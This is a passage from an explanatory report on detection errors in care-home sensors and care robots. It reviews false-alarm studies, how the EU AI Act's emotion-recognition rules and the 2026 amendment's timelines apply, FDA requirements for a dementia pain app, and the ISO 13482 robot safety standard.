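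Sensor alerts can also arrive late. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* (Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent, 2025) examined bed sensors in three Canadian care homes. The sensors sent an update every minute, which overloaded the Wi-Fi at one home and delayed alerts. Only 54% of the staff surveyed said they trusted the notifications, although 80% found the sensors' information useful.

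Monitoring can also make nights better for residents. *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* reports that staff complained of delayed and mistaken alarms but noticed that residents slept better with fewer night rounds. In *To Have One Extra Eye*, a Swedish study, staff found that choosing alarm settings for each resident reduced stress and rushing.

An alarm that detects every bed exit may still fail to prevent harm, because the patient may fall before a nurse arrives. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* reports that a hospital bed alarm detected every exit, though 32% of its alarms were false. But it cites a randomised trial in which greater use of bed alarms had no statistically significant effect on falls.

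### If the robot acted on its own alerts

Even after many false alarms, a robot would respond to the ten-thousandth alert as quickly as to the first, which is an advantage over an overworked night shift. But nobody would discard the false alerts before the robot acted on them.

After its update, the Japanese camera detected 23 of 34 falls and raised 32 false alerts. If staff answered three-quarters of alerts, whether real or false, they would respond to about 17 falls and make 24 unnecessary visits. A robot that acted on every alert would respond to all 23 detected falls but act wrongly 32 times. That would be worthwhile if the robot only asked "Are you all right?", but it might not be if its action could expose someone at a window.

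The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Residents in South Australia were mostly unconcerned by false alerts, and some found the extra attention comforting. But they were reacting to visits from carers, so their tolerance does not show how they would feel if a machine opened the curtains while they were undressed.

Having a person check each alert would be difficult under the curtain rule. The call centre in Wuxi took five minutes to reach the woman's family, while Getir Yaman and colleagues' robot has 30 seconds to refuse a request. A remote worker could decide faster by looking through a camera, as Swedish staff did in *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* to avoid entering rooms unnecessarily. But if the user were undressed, the check would expose her to the worker.

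The field figures can't simply replace the illustrative error rates used earlier for the curtain rule, because they weren't measured when undressed users asked for open curtains. They also concern events that a reviewer can usually confirm on video, and distress is much harder to confirm that way.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which can come from the face, voice, body or movements. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude the detection of obvious expressions, gestures or tones of voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

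Applied to care robots, the definition probably works out as follows:

| What the robot does | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Infers distress from a face, voice or pulse | Yes |
| Infers pain from a face | No |
| Detects shouting or pushing | Only if it uses this to infer an emotion or intention |
| Infers from a pulled-back arm that the user wants to stop | Possibly, since the definition includes intentions |
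| Asks "Are you upset?" and uses only the words of the answer | No, since the words are not biometric data |
| Detects undress | No |

A system's legal duties depend more on its purpose than on its sensors. If stakeholders changed the distress defeater to "unless the user is shouting or pushing the robot away", as suggested earlier, the detector might no longer count as emotion recognition. The user would still risk exposure after a false alarm, but would have fewer legal protections.

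The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A resident's bedroom is also her carer's workplace, so a robot that analysed every face in the room could break the law by inferring the carer's emotions, even if its analysis of the resident was lawful.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

An amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties that matter most for detection errors. With the new dates from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the position is:

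| Duty | Applies from | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No inferring of emotions at work, with the exceptions above | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| Tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 | Not yet |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

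The duty to inform falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A care home that uses a distress detector must therefore already tell residents about it, and visitors too if the system analyses them. For some older systems, the amendment delayed a different transparency duty, on AI-generated content, until 2 December 2026. A care home may satisfy the law by telling a woman with severe dementia that a robot is analysing her face, but she may not understand what that means.

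The Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider will have to give its system an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The law sets no maximum rate of false alarms or misses, but it requires test data that suit the intended users. A test on young actors' faces would therefore be hard to defend for a care-home robot.

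The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. This doesn't require anyone to approve every action. The South Australian trial suggests that such oversight can become weak when the people responsible must deal with 30 false alerts a day.

A distress detector that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified, which could affect a care home run by a local council.

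The amendment treats the robot's physical safety separately. It moved the EU's machinery law to a part of the AI Act where fewer of the Act's duties apply. It also narrowed "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that stops a robot arm when it pulls too hard would surely still qualify as a safety component. A detector used only to decide whether to open the curtains might not, but it could still be high-risk as an emotion recognition system.

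### Medical-device rules and robot safety standards

US medical-device rules deal more directly with detection error. In October 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised PainChek's app for nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia who can't describe their pain. The order lists falsely high pain scores as a health risk because they could lead to inappropriate treatment, and falsely low scores because they could leave pain untreated.

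The order requires the manufacturer to test the software on the intended patients under realistic conditions. The tests must measure accuracy against a clinical reference standard and check whether repeated assessments give consistent results. The label must report the results and identify groups for whom the software may work less well. Like the AI Act, the order sets no maximum error rate.

Keeping a professional involved makes sense because observed behaviour can be a poor guide to what a person feels. The FDA allows the app only as an aid to assessment, alongside other clinical information. A robot that used the score to decide by itself whether to continue dressing someone would go beyond that use.

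The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic and measuring devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. These requirements apply only to products with a medical purpose, so a pain detector sold to guide treatment would normally qualify, but a similar detector sold to make a robot more considerate might not.

The main international standard for the robots themselves is ISO 13482, which covers personal-care robots. Its 2014 edition requires manufacturers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk of harm. They can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one. The standard sets no accuracy target for detecting distress or undress. For the curtain rule, limiting the effects of an error is probably more practical for now. For example, the robot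 could offer a robe before it opens the curtains.
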